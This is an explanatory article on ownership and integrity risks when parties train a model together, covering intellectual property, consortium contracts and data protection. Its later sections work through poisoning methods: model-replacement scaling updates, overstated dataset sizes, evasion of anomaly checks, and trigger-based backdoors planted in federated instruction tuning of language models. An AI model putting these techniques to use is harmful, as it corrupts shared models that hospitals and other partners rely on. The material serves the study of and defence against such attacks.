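# Ownership and integrity threats when several parties train a model together

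## What can each party lose when several train a model together?

Joint training, or collaborative learning, lets several parties build one machine-learning model from data that none of them has alone. A model is essentially a long list of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these gradually until the model's answers fit a set of examples, and more examples usually produce a better model. Many organisations have too few examples of their own and have legal or commercial reasons not to share them. Federated learning is the best-known solution. Each party keeps its data and shares only changes to the parameters. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They intended it for phones, and Google later used it in its Gboard keyboard.

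*Robust and Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Learning* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a hospital that wants a model to find lung cancer in CT scans but has seen too few lung cancer patients to train it. Suppose ten such hospitals agree to train one diagnostic model together, and each expects a copy at the end. Each hospital is a data owner (a party whose data help train the model), a participant (a party that contributes to the training) and a model owner (a party with rights in the model). Collaborations like this exist, though often on a smaller scale. *Training Together, Diagnosing Better* (2025) reports on a multi-site diagnostic model for collagen VI-related dystrophies, a group of rare muscle diseases. In *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation* (2026), centres in Heidelberg and Utrecht jointly trained a model that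 outlines organs for children's radiotherapy.

Each hospital contributes data and computing time and hopes to get a better model than it could have trained alone. A partner could corrupt the model so that it misses certain tumours, collect the model every round without training on any scans, sell its copy, or claim the model as its own work. How easy each of these is depends on what the parties send one another.

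### One round of federated averaging

A central server, the aggregator, starts each round by sending the current parameters, $w_t$, to the hospitals. Hospital $k$ then trains on its own scans. It takes a small batch $b$, computes the gradient $\nabla \ell(w; b)$, which is the direction in which the error on that batch grows fastest, and moves the parameters a short step the other way:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

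The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. The hospital works through its whole dataset like this, perhaps several times, and sends back its result, $w_{t+1}^k$. (Many systems send only the difference from $w_t$, the update, which comes to the same thing.) The aggregator then takes a weighted average over all $K$ hospitals, where $n_k$ is the number of scans at hospital $k$ and $n$ is the total:

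$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Suppose ten hospitals train a model with a single parameter, currently 0.50. One hospital has 1,100 scans and the other nine have 100 each, 2,000 in all. Each hospital's weight is its share of the scans, so the large hospital's is 0.55 and each small one's is 0.05. With a learning rate of $\eta = 0.1$ and a gradient of −0.5 on two successive batches, the large hospital moves the parameter from 0.50 to 0.55 and then to 0.60. If the nine small hospitals all end at 0.40, the new shared value is 0.55 × 0.60 + 9 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.51, and the next round starts from there.

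Even this toy case has two weaknesses. The aggregator never receives a scan, so in the plain protocol it has to trust the $n_k$ that each hospital reports. A small hospital that reported 1,100 scans instead of 100 would raise the total to 3,000 and its own weight from 0.05 to about 0.37, without changing its update. Every hospital also receives the full set of parameters in every round, so it has a working copy long before training ends. *BlackCATT* (2026), a proposal for tracing leaked copies, is motivated by the risk that a participant can take the model and leave once it performs well enough on the participant's own task.

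One dishonest party's influence also depends on how many parties there are and how often each takes part. In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) distinguish training among organisations, typically 2 to 100 of them, from training across phones, which can involve a population of up to ten billion devices. With phones, the server picks perhaps 50 to 5,000 devices per round, and most devices take part at most once. A single dishonest phone may therefore have no effect on the model, while a dishonest hospital that is one of ten and takes part in every round could have an enormous effect.

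Actual deployments are also more complicated than the formula. Firewalls kept the Heidelberg and Utrecht machines from connecting directly, so the Heidelberg side uploaded its weights to a cloud storage service. A stand-in participant on the Utrecht network fetched them for the aggregator, and the new shared model went back the same way. The storage service is one more place where somebody might copy the model. Some designs have no central server, and each participant averages its parameters with those of a few neighbours.

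### Other ways to train together

The hospitals could send their scans to a service they all trust, which would train on the pooled data. That trust may rest on a contract or on a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that hides what it computes and can attest remotely to which program it runs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes how this would work for medical records. The data owner's software checks the attestation before it sends anything, and the attested program can carry conditions, for instance that it deletes the data after training or that only approved hospitals may use the model. This helps protect ownership because no hospital needs to hold a copy of the model, but these protections all depend on the hardware. Avent and colleagues strongly prefer sending updates to such an environment over sending raw examples, because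 a break-in would then expose much less.

Split learning cuts the model in two. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) proposed it for hospitals that want to share neither raw data nor the details of the model. As *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the hospital runs a scan $x$ through the first layers and sends the intermediate result, $a = f_c(x)$, to the server. The server runs the remaining layers to get the prediction, $\hat{y} = f_s(a)$, computes the error, and returns its gradient with respect to $a$, which the hospital uses to correct its own layers. The hospital never holds the server's half of the model. In tests on five health datasets, *Split Learning for Distributed Collaborative Training of Deep Learning Models* (2023) found split learning about as useful as federated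 learning, with better protection for the model. It is slower, though, and needs more communication. In a later variant, *Client-Cooperative Split Learning* (2026), one party brings the data and several others each train a segment of the model. These trainers are a new kind of claimant, because they contribute no data but still want proof of their work.

In model merging, each hospital trains a model by itself, and someone then combines the parameters, in the simplest case by averaging them once. Whether this works depends heavily on the parameters the models started from. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks to read handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images, and averaged them. The average was much worse than either network when the two had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a clearly lower error on the full training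 set than the better network. The ten hospitals would therefore want a common starting model, and if an outside company supplied it, that company would be an eleventh party with a claim on the result.

Owners can also train separate modules and combine them. *FlexOlmo* (2025) does this for language models with a "mixture of experts", a design in which a router sends each input to some of several sub-networks. Each data owner trains its own expert on data that nobody else sees, and the experts are then combined into one model without joint training. Combining them with an expert trained on public data gave an average relative improvement of 41%, and the resulting model beat earlier merging methods by 10.1% on average. The most important feature for ownership is that an owner can later remove its expert without the rest of the model needing retraining, which federated averaging does not allow.

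### One owner or many

*Privacy and Security Implications of Cloud-Based AI Services* (Luqman, Mahesh and Chattopadhyay, 2024) sorts machine-learning systems by whether they have one or many data owners and one or many model owners. In the ordinary case there is one of each, as when a firm trains a model on its own delivery records. A system with one data owner and many model owners might, for example, use a single dataset for several tasks. Gboard has many data owners and one model owner, because typing on many phones trains one next-word predictor, which every contributing phone may use. The paper's own example of a system with many data owners and many model owners is personalised federated learning, in which each participant adapts the shared model to its own data and owns the adapted version.

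The ten hospitals are a many-and-many case if each tunes the shared model to its own scanners. Their category is less clear if they jointly own one identical model, because the names of the four categories refer to the number of models, while the accompanying table gives the number of owners. The many-and-many case still seems right for them, because several parties hold a full copy and several have a claim to it, and these two features cause the difficulty. When a model has one owner who keeps it private, a copy on someone else's server is suspicious. Here possession proves very little, since ten parties have the model legitimately and a copy found elsewhere could have come from any of them.

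Luqman and colleagues' scheme lists manipulated updates and backdoors as threats only when a model has many owners, which is hard to defend. A phone that helps train Gboard also sends in updates, and it can falsify them just as a hospital can. Having many contributors therefore makes corruption possible even when the model has a single owner. The number of owners matters for disputes over the trained model.

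### Ownership and integrity

Ownership of a model includes the rights to use it, license it to others, exclude outsiders, be credited for it, and withdraw from it. Whether the law grants a hospital any of these rights is a separate matter. A hospital can lose some and keep the rest. If a partner sells its copy to a software company, the other nine can go on using the model, but they lose the power to exclude outsiders and probably most of what they could have earned from a licence. If the aggregator's operator publishes the model under its own name, the hospitals lose the credit. Withdrawal is the hardest right to honour under federated averaging, because nobody can subtract one hospital's contribution from the 0.51 once later rounds have built on it. The straightforward remedy is to train again without that hospital.

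The usual technical support for these rights is a watermark, a secret mark put into a model so that its owner can recognise it later. As Allen and colleagues point out, a watermark helps only after a model has been stolen, and it has limited effect, at least for models that generate text or images.

A model has integrity if it does what honest training would have made it do. An inaccurate model can still have integrity, as when ten honest hospitals train a poor model because their scans are poor. Integrity is hard to check because nobody has the honestly trained model to compare with. Heterogeneous data, meaning data that differ in kind from one participant to the next, make it harder. In the collagen VI work, sites acquired their images in different ways. Such differences make honest updates differ too, so an unusual update may come from an unusual microscope or from a dishonest participant.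 Attesting the program does not guarantee integrity either, since an attested program can run correctly on scans that somebody mislabelled on purpose.

Poisoning means corrupting a model through its training. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes two routes. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters training examples, for instance by labelling tumours as healthy tissue. In model poisoning, the attacker manipulates the parameters directly, which in federated learning means sending a false update. Model poisoning gives the attacker more freedom than data poisoning, because a participant can skip the prescribed training and submit any numbers it likes. The attacker may aim to ruin the model's overall accuracy, which would leave a participating hospital with a useless model. NIST counts this as an attack on availability rather than integrity.

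An attacker may also aim to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. A backdoored cancer detector could perform normally on every test scan and still report "healthy" whenever a scan has a small mark in one corner. NIST describes the attacker as adding the trigger to the input when the model is used. Avent and colleagues also cite attacks that don't require altering the input, because the trigger is a natural feature of the object. For example, a model could be made to label all green cars as birds.

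### Who may cheat, and with what

The table sets out what each party is in a position to do in plain federated learning, without extra protection.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change | What it may want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data owner that takes part in training | Its own data; the full shared model in every round it joins | Its examples and labels; its update; the dataset size it reports | A model that fails on chosen cases; the model without the work; a copy to use or sell |
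| Model owner | All parameters of the model that it brought or received | The starting model, if it supplied one; its own copy afterwards | Sole credit; sales outside the agreement; a copy free of its partners' marks |
| Aggregator | Every update and every version of the model, but no raw data | The average; the choice of participants; the copy that each one receives | A model that serves its operator; title to the result; knowledge about the participants' data |
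| Outsider | Answers to its queries, or the parameters if someone releases or leaks them | Inputs to the finished model; public data that participants may collect | A free copy; a wrong answer on demand; recognition as owner of a model it did not train |

Not everyone in the table intends to do damage. Avent and colleagues separate malicious parties, which tamper with the training, from "honest-but-curious" ones, which follow the protocol but study what they receive. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues class free-riding, which is taking the joint model without doing a share of the training, as exploitative rather than malicious. Free-riders and thieves both want the model to be good, so a defence that checks only for harm to the model can miss them.

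The rows also overlap. *SoK* (2026), a survey of colluding attackers, splits an ordinary training pipeline into eight roles, including data owner, model trainer, model owner and client of the finished service. Each of the ten hospitals fills these four roles at once, so it can combine powers from several rows. It can poison the model as a trainer and later, as a part-owner, sell the copy it kept. Where nobody checks identities, it may even join twice. *BlackCATT* considers a participant that poses as two data owners to get more than one copy of the model.

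Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the aggregator see only the sum of the updates. In the one-parameter example, the operator would learn that the weighted changes came to +0.01, but not that the large hospital had pushed the parameter up while the nine small ones pushed it down. This protects the hospitals from an operator who wants to extract their data from their updates, but it also prevents an honest operator from inspecting a dishonest hospital's harmful update.

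## Who owns a jointly trained model in law and by contract?

When the ten hospitals finish training, each holds the same long list of numbers, the model's parameters, and it is unclear whether any of them owns it. Intellectual property law protects inventions, creative works and secrets, and trained parameters fit none of these categories well. In practice, the hospitals own roughly what their agreement gives them, and the agreement binds only those who signed it.

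### Rights in the parameters

Copyright protects what a person has created. A training program produces the parameters, and nobody chooses them one by one. For this reason, *8 Points about AI Development Agreements*, a guide to the Japanese government's model contracts by the Japanese law firm Storia Law, treats parameters as neither a "work" nor an "invention" under Japanese law. The result is probably similar under American law. The US Copyright Office refuses to register purely AI-generated works, and the Supreme Court let that position stand in March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*). That dispute concerned a picture, though, and a developer could still argue that choosing the data and the training schedule was creative enough to qualify for copyright. Copyright does cover the code that runs a model, but a thief can often run the parameters with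 other code.

A patent can cover a new network structure or training method. It would normally go to whoever devised the method, which is unlikely to be a hospital that only supplied scans. A patent doesn't cover a particular set of numbers, so stealing the parameters of an ordinary network doesn't infringe one. The inventor must also be human, a requirement that Henderson (2026), in *Data sharing and IP in AI drug discovery*, found in every jurisdiction that had examined the question in substance. When engineers at ten institutions contribute, it may be hard to establish which of them qualify as inventors.

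The EU and the UK also have a database right, which protects substantial investment in collecting data even if the data are not creative. A hospital may well hold this right in its archive of scans. The right fits the model poorly, because a database is legally a collection of independent items that people can look up individually, and a single parameter means nothing by itself. Getty Images, a picture agency, relied on the right when it sued Stability AI, the maker of an image generator, in London. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, that claim did not reach judgment because Getty had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

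Trade secret law fits best. It protects valuable information that its holder keeps secret, and it doesn't require creativity. Japan also protects "limited provision data", which a holder supplies to selected recipients under access controls, a description that seems to fit a consortium. The weakness of trade secret protection is that ten hospitals must all keep the model secret. One careless member could end the protection for everyone, and publishing the model would also end it. Storia Law concludes that where neither category applies, nobody holds any right in the parameters, and the parties have to agree on who may use them and how.

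### Can a data owner claim the model?

A hospital might argue that it partly owns a model because the model came out of its scans. Getty made a related argument against Stability AI, claiming that the link between its pictures and the model's weights (parameters) was enough to make the model an infringing copy, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve. The High Court rejected this in November 2025, holding that a model must store an actual copy to count as an infringing one. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) quotes the judge's finding that the weights are "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". Tobitt (2025) reports in *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’* that a judge gave Getty permission to appeal because the point could affect AI models and software generally. Getty was due to argue its case before the Court of Appeal in November 2026.

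American data owners have had more success challenging the training itself. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that Ross Intelligence infringed copyright by training a legal research service on Westlaw's material, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026).

Neither case helps a hospital much. Getty and Westlaw objected to training they had not allowed, whereas the hospitals agreed to theirs, so a hospital would have a similar claim only if a partner went beyond the agreed use. Much medical data may also not be protected by copyright. A data owner that wins such a case can get damages or an order to stop the use, but it doesn't become a part-owner of the model. If Getty wins its appeal, data owners will have a stronger bargaining position, but they still won't own any of the model.

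### Data, starting model, joint model and derivatives

"The model" is too vague a term for an agreement. The hospitals need separate rules for the data each contributes, the model they start from, the model they train together, and whatever anyone later builds on it.

MELLODDY, a European project that ran from 2019 to 2022, built some of these divisions into the model itself. Ten drug companies wanted to predict how molecules would behave in their laboratory tests, and each treated its data as trade secrets. Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues (2022), in *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*, describe a network with a common trunk and private heads:

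$$h = \sigma(W_0 x), \qquad \hat{y}_n = W_n h$$

Here $x$ describes a molecule. The trunk's parameters $W_0$, followed by a fixed function $\sigma$, turn it into an intermediate result $h$. Company $n$'s head, $W_n$, turns $h$ into predictions for that company's own tests. The companies trained $W_0$ jointly and each ended up with a copy, but no company saw a competitor's $W_n$. The design also allowed companies with tests in common to train a shared head, which only the contributing companies would receive. Hospitals could do the same with shared layers for reading scans and private final layers for their own diagnoses.

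The server's operator got no copy of the trunk. Each company added random numbers to its update, in pairs that cancelled out when the updates were summed. It also added a series of secret numbers known to all the companies but not to the server. The server could therefore add up the updates but could not read the total, which left one fewer party that might leak the trunk or claim it.

The starting model's licence may limit what the consortium can do with the jointly trained model. In *学習用データセットおよび学習済みモデルのライセンスに関する法的問題*, a Japanese paper on licensing datasets and trained models, 板倉, 熊谷 and 猪谷 (2022) note that people often distribute both under open-source licences even though neither is a copyright work, but consider such a licence valid when it is not immediately clear whether copyright applies.

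*Project Tapestry* (2026) is the most ambitious current attempt to separate all four. It is run by the AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations that wants institutions and countries to train a large general-purpose model together. Partners keep their data and computers, contribute to a shared base model, and may each build a derivative that they "fully own and control". The project's technical website describes a plan to begin with an existing open model and move to consortium-owned base models later.

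The law cannot give a partner everything that "fully own" implies. The other partners can agree not to claim a derivative, but they cannot create a property right in its parameters that would bind outsiders. The terms for the base model are also unfinished. When the project reported its first result on September 1, 2026, its data governance requirements were at version 0.1, and it still had to turn them into something partners could sign over the following months. For that result, sites in India and Australia trained together, but the Indian site had faster machines, finished its data first and merged only a couple of its peer's updates. The partners would have to settle in their agreement whether such a small exchange makes the resulting model a joint one.

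### Use, sale and profit

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) published its Contract Guidelines on Utilization of AI and Data in 2018 and updated them in 2019. They include a template contract between a vendor that develops a model and a user that commissions it. Article 16 allocates copyright to the vendor, the user or both, and Article 17 gives other intellectual property to whoever created it. Storia Law considers the terms of use much more important in negotiations than ownership. For the hospitals, these terms would determine whether a member may use the model beyond its own patients, retrain it or license it to a software company, and whether it owes the others a share of any resulting income. They might let every member use the model clinically but require seven of ten votes for a sale.

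The two-party contract needs adapting. In 2025 government guidelines, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications considers METI's account of rights still useful but warns that many AI projects no longer fit the vendor-and-user pattern. METI had already noted, in the part of its guidelines on data, that companies were increasingly sharing data through common platforms.

Dividing the income fairly is difficult too. Oldenhof and colleagues call the Shapley value the "silver bullet" for scoring contributions, but say it is not feasible to compute in many real cases. Under this method, each member receives the average of what it adds over all the orders in which members could join. Suppose hospital A's own model would earn 60, hospital B's would earn 40, and a joint model earns 120. A adds 60 if it joins first and 80 if it joins second, so it gets 70. B adds 40 or 60, so it gets 50.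 With ten hospitals, an exact calculation needs the value of a model for each of 1,023 groups. Approximations that need less computation usually require access to the individual updates or data, which secure aggregation hides. A fixed split, agreed in advance, may be less fair but is much easier to apply.

Some consortia avoid the question of ownership by publishing everything openly. Henderson contrasts MELLODDY with OpenADMET, which publishes its data and models on how the body handles drugs and how toxic they are. With open publication, members don't have to decide who may use the results, but they still need rules about corrupted contributions.

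### When a member leaves

A hospital that leaves has a working copy of the model, and the remaining nine have a model trained partly on its scans. The agreement has to specify whether the departing hospital may keep using its last version, whether the others may keep training theirs, and what happens to derivatives already in use. Without such terms, a hospital could threaten to leave just before a sale and demand a better price.

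A member's departure can also reveal which data it contributed. Someone may test whether a particular record was used to train the model and get a positive result before the member leaves but a negative one afterwards, which suggests that the record belonged to that member. Oldenhof and colleagues propose a legal control that allows members to join or leave only in groups. This protects confidentiality but slows exit, and a hospital with an urgent reason to leave may have to wait until other members are leaving too.

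Tapestry's website lists a right to exit among its aims. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026) describes the project's planning meeting in Paris, where one of its architects discussed keeping a history of contributions so that maintainers could roll back individual ones. That would help mainly with recent updates that later training has not yet built on.

### Corrupted contributions and leaks

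If one hospital's mislabelled scans make the model miss tumours, a rule that this hospital pays works only if the others can identify it. In MELLODDY's risk analysis, Oldenhof and colleagues largely set deliberate corruption aside, reasoning that a company that manipulated its data could lose more accuracy than its partners and so had no real incentive to do it. This seems reasonable for an attacker who needs an accurate model. The argument is weaker for a backdoor, which can leave accuracy on ordinary inputs intact, and it doesn't cover carelessness.

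An agreement can instead impose duties that others can check. MELLODDY's partners used shared code and followed a jointly approved manual to prepare their data. An outside firm audited the platform, and at least three drug companies had to review every later code change. A hospital could prove that it had followed such a manual, though not that its doctors had labelled every scan correctly. The members could share the cost of losses that nobody can trace, or buy insurance against them. The Japanese ministry recommends spreading new risks among the parties and suggests liability insurance in some cases. It also points out that a contract divides responsibility only among its parties, so a misdiagnosed patient could still hold a hospital responsible, regardless of what the ten had agreed.

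If a member sells its copy of the model, the other hospitals can sue that member for breach of contract. The buyer signed nothing, so the hospitals would probably need trade secret law to sue the buyer. The agreement should therefore name who may sue, who pays for the case and who receives any damages, and it has to exclude the suspected leaker from those decisions. A separate legal entity that holds the rights and sues for everyone would be simpler, and Tapestry's planners intend to host their project within the Alliance's non-profit structure.

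### What data protection law adds

A hospital cannot contract out of its duties to patients. Keeping the data on local systems does not exempt anyone from these duties either, according to a paper on federated learning by the European Data Protection Supervisor and Spain's data protection agency (2025). The paper is a factual account, not a policy position. Local training still needs a valid legal basis, transparency towards patients, data minimisation and security. The parties must also assess, case by case and from the start, whether the updates and the finished model count as personal data, which depends on whether someone could extract information about an individual from them. Extraction is possible, though it is difficult and usually works for only a fraction of the training data. In MELLODDY, tests for whether a given compound had been in the training data were over 90% accurate when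 run on one company's update.

Ownership is limited if the cancer model counts as personal data. Selling a copy would then mean disclosing patient data, and a clause that permits sublicensing would not make the sale lawful. One hospital's mistake may also affect the others. The European Data Protection Board's opinion of December 2024, which eucrim summarises, addresses the consequences of unlawful processing during a model's development.

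Data protection law is also relevant to integrity. In federated learning, nobody can compare the sources and check the whole dataset for errors, as a developer can with pooled data. The Supervisor's paper therefore calls for special procedures to manage data quality. It suggests looking for outliers among the updates to detect poisoning, but it also recommends secure aggregation, which hides the individual updates. The agreement should state which protection takes priority, or require a technique that provides some of both.

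### Promises that need technical evidence

A member could retrain the joint model on new data or distil it, which means training a new model on the old one's inputs and outputs. Storia Law warns that an agreement's terms on ownership and use may not apply to the resulting model, because its parameters can look completely unrelated to the old ones. The firm therefore recommends an explicit ban on both, as in Article 19 of METI's model contract. To prove a breach, the hospitals would still have to show that the new model came from theirs. The firm also suggests restricting business with models that do a similar job, for a fixed period or scope. A competing product is easier to observe than a secret training run. But among ten competing companies, such a clause could itself break competition law, as the firm acknowledges.

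Several other promises have the same weakness.

| Promise | Why a breach is hard to prove | Evidence that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Not to retrain or distil the model | The new parameters need not resemble the old ones | A watermark that survives the change |
| Not to pass on a copy | All ten members hold identical copies | A different mark in each copy |
| To train honestly on real data | Secure aggregation hides individual updates | Logs, or proof of which program ran |
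| To delete the model on leaving | A hidden copy leaves no trace with the other members | Hardware that never released the parameters |

Logs are the easiest of these to require in a contract. The Japanese ministry says they could serve as objective evidence after an accident, but that disclosing them can harm security and competitiveness. The hospitals would have to decide before training starts who stores the logs and who may open them, because a hospital accused of corrupting the model has little reason to hand over its own logs.

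## How can one participant corrupt the shared model?

A participant, such as a hospital, can corrupt the shared model through its data or through its update. It can aim either to make the model less accurate in general or to plant a backdoor. Researchers measure an attack on accuracy by how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost. They measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted, and they also check that accuracy on ordinary inputs has stayed the same.

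A moderate loss of accuracy can go unnoticed for a long time. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a standard set of handwritten characters, on which honest federated training reaches about 85% accuracy. An attack might hold the model to between 78% and 82%, and an operator who has never seen the 85% model would take that for the best result the data allow. Crude attacks, such as reversing an update or replacing part of it with zeros, are easier to catch because the result looks unlike any honest update. Subtler attacks stay close to the average honest update, and *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites one that lowered performance by up to 20%.

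Li and colleagues also consider attackers who want the model to be unfair as well as inaccurate. These attackers falsify a sensitive attribute in their own records, for instance by recording women as men, and add random noise to their updates. One measure of the resulting unfairness is

$$\left|\Pr(\hat{y}=1 \mid a=0, y=1) - \Pr(\hat{y}=1 \mid a=1, y=1)\right|$$

where $y=1$ means that a patient has the disease, $\hat{y}=1$ that the model detects it, and $a$ is the patient's group. If the model finds 90% of women's tumours and 70% of men's, the difference is 0.20. Hospitals that tested only overall accuracy could easily miss it.

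### Why averaging is fragile

Computer scientists call a participant "Byzantine" if it may send anything at all, through malice or malfunction. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no linear combination of updates tolerates even one such participant. A linear combination multiplies each update $u_k$ by a fixed, non-zero weight $\lambda_k$ and adds up the results:

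$$F(u_1, \dots, u_K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k u_k$$

Federated averaging is a rule of this kind, with each hospital's share of the scans as its weight. Suppose hospital $K$ wants the result to be some vector $U$ of its own choosing. It sends

$$u_K = \frac{1}{\lambda_K}\left(U - \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \lambda_k u_k\right)$$

When the aggregator multiplies this by $\lambda_K$ and adds the other terms, the honest contributions cancel and only $U$ remains. Changing the weights doesn't prevent this, because a dishonest hospital with a small weight can just send larger numbers, and the aggregator could give it a weight of zero only if it already knew which hospital was dishonest.

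The proof assumes that the attacker can see everyone else's update before sending its own and can send numbers of any size. A hospital in plain federated learning sees only the shared model, not the other participants' updates. Robust aggregation rules are designed to avoid the proof's result by being nonlinear, for example by discarding outliers.

### Replacing the model in a single round

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed that an attacker can do nearly as well without seeing the other updates. In their version of federated learning, the server adds up the updates from the $m$ participants it has picked for the round, divides the sum by a fixed number $\gamma$, and adds the result to the current model $w_t$:

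$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{\gamma}\sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i$$

If all ten hospitals take part with equal weight, $\gamma$ is 10. The attacker first trains its own version of the model, $X$, which does the ordinary task well and also contains the backdoor. It wants $X$ to become the next shared model, so it sets $w_{t+1} = X$ and solves for its own update:

$$u_m = \gamma\,(X - w_t) - \sum_{i=1}^{m-1} u_i$$

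The attacker doesn't know the sum of the honest updates, but late in training these updates largely cancel out, so the sum is close to zero and the attacker can leave it out. This leaves $\gamma(X - w_t)$, the difference between the attacker's model and the current one, scaled up by $\gamma$ to offset the division when updates are combined.

Suppose the model has a single parameter, now at 0.50, and ten hospitals' updates are averaged to change it. Nine hospitals send honest updates of +0.01 each, and the tenth wants the parameter to be 0.80. The average update must therefore be +0.30, so the ten updates must add up to 3.00. The honest updates total 0.09, so the attacker must send +2.91. If it doesn't know the honest updates, it can send +3.00 and move the parameter to 0.809, which is probably close enough. If it sends +0.30 without scaling it up, the parameter moves only to 0.539. An attacker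 who only trains on poisoned data gets roughly this result, because averaging dilutes its update.

A participant can make the attack easier by overstating the size of its dataset. If the tenth hospital claimed as many scans as the other nine together, it would have half the total weight, and an update of +0.59 would be enough.

An update of +2.91 stands out among nine of +0.01, but secure aggregation would hide it. In this toy case, the operator would still see a total of 3.00 instead of about 0.10. A real attacker can train $X$ to stay close to the current model, so the total also looks normal. For servers that do inspect individual updates, Bagdasaryan and colleagues had the attacker train the model to be accurate on both tasks and to score low on the server's anomaly test. Such a test is easier to pass when participants' data differ.

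In one experiment, 100 participants trained an image classifier, and the server picked ten of them in each round. The attacker wanted the model to classify cars with certain features, such as racing stripes, as birds. One scaled-up update from one participant in one round brought the backdoor's success rate to almost 100%, with no effect on ordinary accuracy. Poisoned data without scaling failed to plant the backdoor in one round. When attackers could return in later rounds, 1% of the participants achieved as much with scaling as 20% did with poisoned data alone.

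The second test used a word predictor trained on the posts of about 80,000 Reddit users. The attacker wanted it to complete a certain sentence with a chosen word. With scaling, eight dishonest participants were enough for a 50% success rate. The paper's introduction puts the number needed for data poisoning at 400, while its results section puts it at 2.5% of participants, which would be about 2,000. By either figure, data poisoning would need at least 50 times as many participants as scaling.

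Backdoors planted this way fade as honest participants keep training the model. A backdoor for green cars faded sooner than one for cars in front of a striped wall, perhaps because honest participants had more images resembling green cars. In the word predictor, backdoors with common trigger sentences also faded faster, though even a fairly weak one worked for more than 20 rounds. An attacker with only one chance would therefore prefer to attack in a late round and use a rare trigger.

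### Corrupting pooled data

The scaling trick works only if a participant can submit its own update. If the hospitals pool their scans in a trusted execution environment, each hospital sends only records, so none can send +2.91. Hayes and Ohrimenko (2019), in *Contamination Attacks and Mitigation in Multi-Party Machine Learning*, studied how much damage false records can do in this setting.

In one design, a trusted server trains a joint model on everyone's data and a local model on each party's data alone. A party receives the joint model only if it makes fewer errors than the local model on that party's validation records, which the server keeps out of training. This rule discourages parties from sending useless data, which would make the joint model too inaccurate to release. An attacker must therefore contribute mostly useful data while teaching the model one false association. For example,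 a malicious bank could submit data that links a particular race or gender to rejected mortgage applications. Other banks that use the joint model would then turn these clients away, and the malicious bank could sign them up.

The experiments divided three public datasets among ten parties. In two of the datasets, each party had 2,000 records. The attacker picked an attribute and a label, then edited some of its own records so that the two occurred together. The table gives the share of validation records with the chosen attribute that the model assigned to the attacker's label.

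| Task | False association | No false records | 5% false records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict education level | Black people and low education | 0% | 22% |
| Predict credit card default | Single men and default | 11% | 23% |
| Sort newsgroup posts by topic | The word "Computer" and baseball | 0% | 37% |
| Sort newsgroup posts by topic | The word "BMW" and baseball | 0% | 38% |

The 5% is a share of the whole pool, so a single attacker among ten equal parties had to falsify half of its own records. The joint model still beat the local models on average and passed the release rule. Unlike a typical backdoor attacker, the malicious bank doesn't need to alter any inputs later, because single men will apply for credit anyway.

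Three simple checks proved unreliable or too costly. The server could look at accuracy for each label separately, compare the parties' data statistically, or leave out one party at a time and see what changed. The defence that worked was adversarial training, in which two networks train against each other. The main network $f$ makes the prediction, and a second network $g$ looks at $f$'s output and guesses which party supplied the record. Training rewards $f$ for correct predictions and for making $g$ fail:

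$$\min_{f}\max_{g}\; c\,L_g - L_f$$

$L_f$ and $L_g$ are higher the better each network performs its task, and $c$, which was 3 in the experiments, sets the weight of the defence. A false association found only in one party's records would help $g$ identify that party, so $f$ learns to ignore it. The server doesn't need to know which party is dishonest or which attribute that party has chosen. On the education data, the defence kept the false association close to its level in a local model, and still reduced the association when the attacker controlled seven of the ten parties.

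The defence could reduce accuracy when hospitals have different kinds of patients. If one of them is a cancer centre, a scan's origin there is a good reason to expect a tumour, and $f$ would have to give up some of that information. Hayes and Ohrimenko acknowledge that a network may be unable to be both optimal and independent of the source. In their one test on dissimilar data, with records divided among nine parties by occupation, accuracy fell only from 71.5% to 70.9%. However, records split by occupation may differ less than those of a cancer centre and a general hospital.

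### Poison that honest participants carry

Participants who train a language model together often use text they did not write, such as public collections of conversations with chatbots. An outsider can add poisoned examples to such a collection, and honest participants may then train on them. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, tested this for instruction tuning, the stage in which a language model learns to follow requests. All the participants and the server were honest.

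Ten participants tuned two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, each with about seven billion parameters, to answer factual questions. Either an ordinary word, "Firstly", or a rare string of letters triggered the attack. When poisoned examples made up 10% of the training data and were spread across all participants, the attack succeeded on 93% to more than 99% of questions containing the trigger. When they made up 2%, it succeeded on over 70%. Accuracy on questions without the trigger barely changed.

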